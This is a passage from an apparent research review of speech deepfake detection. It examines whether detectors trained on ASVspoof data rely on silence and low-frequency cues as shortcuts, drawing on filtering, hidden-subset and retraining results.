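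Rubio and colleagues also assume that pauses contain few genuine traces. The pauses that Zhang and colleagues examined are evidence against this. The assumption matters little when a tester adds silence, but trimming silence removes both the length of the pauses and whatever they contained.

Rubio and colleagues' weakest argument concerns low frequencies. Removing everything below 2 kHz from both classes raised the detection cost of all five detectors. The paper reasons that because all five got worse, the filtering must have hidden real traces of spoofing rather than removed a shortcut in one dataset. If so, most of the added errors should be accepted spoofs. The next table gives estimates of the change in each kind of error, calculated from the published costs and again assuming the usual normalisation.

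| Training data and augmentation | Spoofs accepted (points) | Bona fide rejected (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, RawBoost, XLS-R kept fixed | −4 | +94 |
| 2019, RawBoost | +6 | +4 |
| 2019, wide mix | −7 | +90 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5, RawBoost | +4 | +20 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5, wide mix | −2 | +53 |

Three of the five detectors accepted fewer spoofs, and four made most of their new errors by rejecting real speech. Real speech with no sound below 2 kHz is unlike anything in their training data, and that mismatch would explain this pattern at least as well. The low frequencies may also contain evidence that a voice is human, since the pitch and most of the energy of speech are there. The second detector lost little performance, which suggests that the higher frequencies contain enough to tell real speech from spoofs. But this detector also relied most on silence, and the filter does not remove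 pauses, so the pauses may explain its result.

Training a detector on filtered recordings of both real and fake speech would help show why performance fell. If the error then fell back close to its old level, the filtered recordings still contained the information the detector needed, and the problem was the mismatch between training and test conditions. Rubio and colleagues did not run this test. In the two studies of band-limited speech described in the mu-law section, further training recovered most of the lost performance, but those studies filtered out different frequencies.

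The other filters, which removed 2–5 kHz or 5–8 kHz from both classes, generally raised the cost by no more than about 0.04. The exception was the detector with the fixed XLS-R, whose cost rose from 0.11 to 0.26 without the 5–8 kHz band.

### Hidden test sets without pauses

Liu and colleagues, the organisers of ASVspoof 2021, tested how silence affected entrants' detectors by adding a hidden subset to each task. They picked real and fake recordings at random, then used a program to remove the non-speech and any piece of speech shorter than 50 milliseconds. For the deepfake task, they used only recordings from the 2019 source.

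The ten best entries in the telephone and deepfake tasks did clearly worse on speech with the pauses removed, and the loss was larger for text-to-speech than for voice conversion. This fits the idea that detectors use silence as a cue, since voice conversion keeps the pauses of the original recording. Cutting and joining speech also creates unfamiliar audio, so domain shift may explain some of the loss. But both kinds of spoof were cut in the same way, so domain shift is unlikely to explain why text-to-speech had the larger loss.

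The third task was to detect replayed speech, meaning a recording of a real person played to a microphone through a loudspeaker. Replaying a recording doesn't change the length of its pauses, yet detectors did worse on this task too when the pauses were removed. Like Müller and colleagues, Liu and colleagues accept the content of pauses as a legitimate cue. A drop in performance after trimming therefore doesn't prove that a detector used a shortcut.

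Researchers now use the hidden subsets as ordinary test sets. In *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection*, Dao, Matrouf and Evans (2026) trained three XLS-R detectors on ASVspoof 5. The detectors' EERs were 12.1% to 13.7% on the hidden telephone subset and 3.9% to 5.5% on the ASVspoof 5 test set. The researchers did not score the same recordings with the pauses left in, so these figures don't show how much the missing pauses raised the EERs.

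The results for single algorithms show why that comparison is necessary. The best of the three detectors overall had an EER of 37.57% on A19, a voice conversion system. According to Zhang and colleagues, A19 converts only the voiced parts and leaves the pauses unchanged from the original recording. Removing those pauses should therefore take away little that helps a detector, and in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* trimming hardly changed the EER for A19. The EER is probably high because A19 is hard to detect, especially over telephone lines, and not because the detector lost a shortcut.

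Rubio and colleagues say the silence cue is weaker in the 2021 data because the organisers removed the opening silence from bona fide speech. Liu and colleagues describe such cutting only in the hidden subsets, where it was applied to both bona fide and deepfake speech. Rubio and colleagues may have included hidden recordings in their 2021 test, which would make their results for that year harder to compare with those of other studies.

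### Retraining and testing on other data

Comparing results with silence trimmed from the training data, the test data, both or neither shows how much of a loss comes from test conditions that differ from training. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* reports all four results for small classifiers that use features from an unchanged WavLM Base. These are the EERs in per cent for features from the fourth layer, on the ASVspoof 2019 test set.

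| Training data | Untrimmed test | Trimmed test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | 1.48 | 7.75 |
| Trimmed | 5.37 | 5.99 |

Trimming silence from only the test recordings raised the EER by 6.3 points. Training on trimmed recordings reduced this increase by 1.8 points, so unfamiliar conditions explain less than a third of the loss. The silence contained information that the classifier could not replace. The classifier trained on trimmed speech had similar EERs with and without silence, so it no longer depended on silence.

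These four results can't separate a shortcut from a genuine trace of synthesis in the pauses, because losing either would leave the error high after retraining. In-the-Wild, the collection of speech from social media, can help because the silence cue is reversed there. The median opening silence is 0.00 seconds for real speech and 0.24 seconds for spoofs, and a classifier that learned from silence in the 2019 data has an EER between 49% and 58% there. With features from the fifth layer, trimming both training and test speech raised the EER on the 2019 data from 1.37% to 5.03% but lowered it on In-the-Wild by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). A genuine trace of synthesis should help on both datasets, so a cue that helps on one and hurts on the other is most likely a shortcut.

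Trimming leaves some of the cue in place. After trimming at 40 dB, a classifier given only the remaining silence still had an EER of about 33% to 36% on the 2019 test set. Stricter settings remove more, but at 15 dB half of the bona fide files lost at least 54% of their length, which probably included quiet speech. Testers who trim should run the nuisance classifier again afterwards.

Comparing results for each spoofing algorithm can also help. Trimming had the largest effect on A10, which combines the text-to-speech model Tacotron 2 with the vocoder WaveRNN. Its EER rose from about 3–4.5% to 20–29%. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) describes a detector made of separate "experts", each trained to recognise one kind of flaw, with scores calibrated as log-likelihood ratios. The researchers added an expert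 that used only the lengths of the silences. It gave a log-likelihood ratio above 2 on spoofs made with Tacotron 2 and WaveRNN, where the other experts' scores gave little evidence of spoofing. The other experts didn't need retraining, so a developer with this kind of detector can test a suspected shortcut by adding an expert for it and checking how much the overall error falls.
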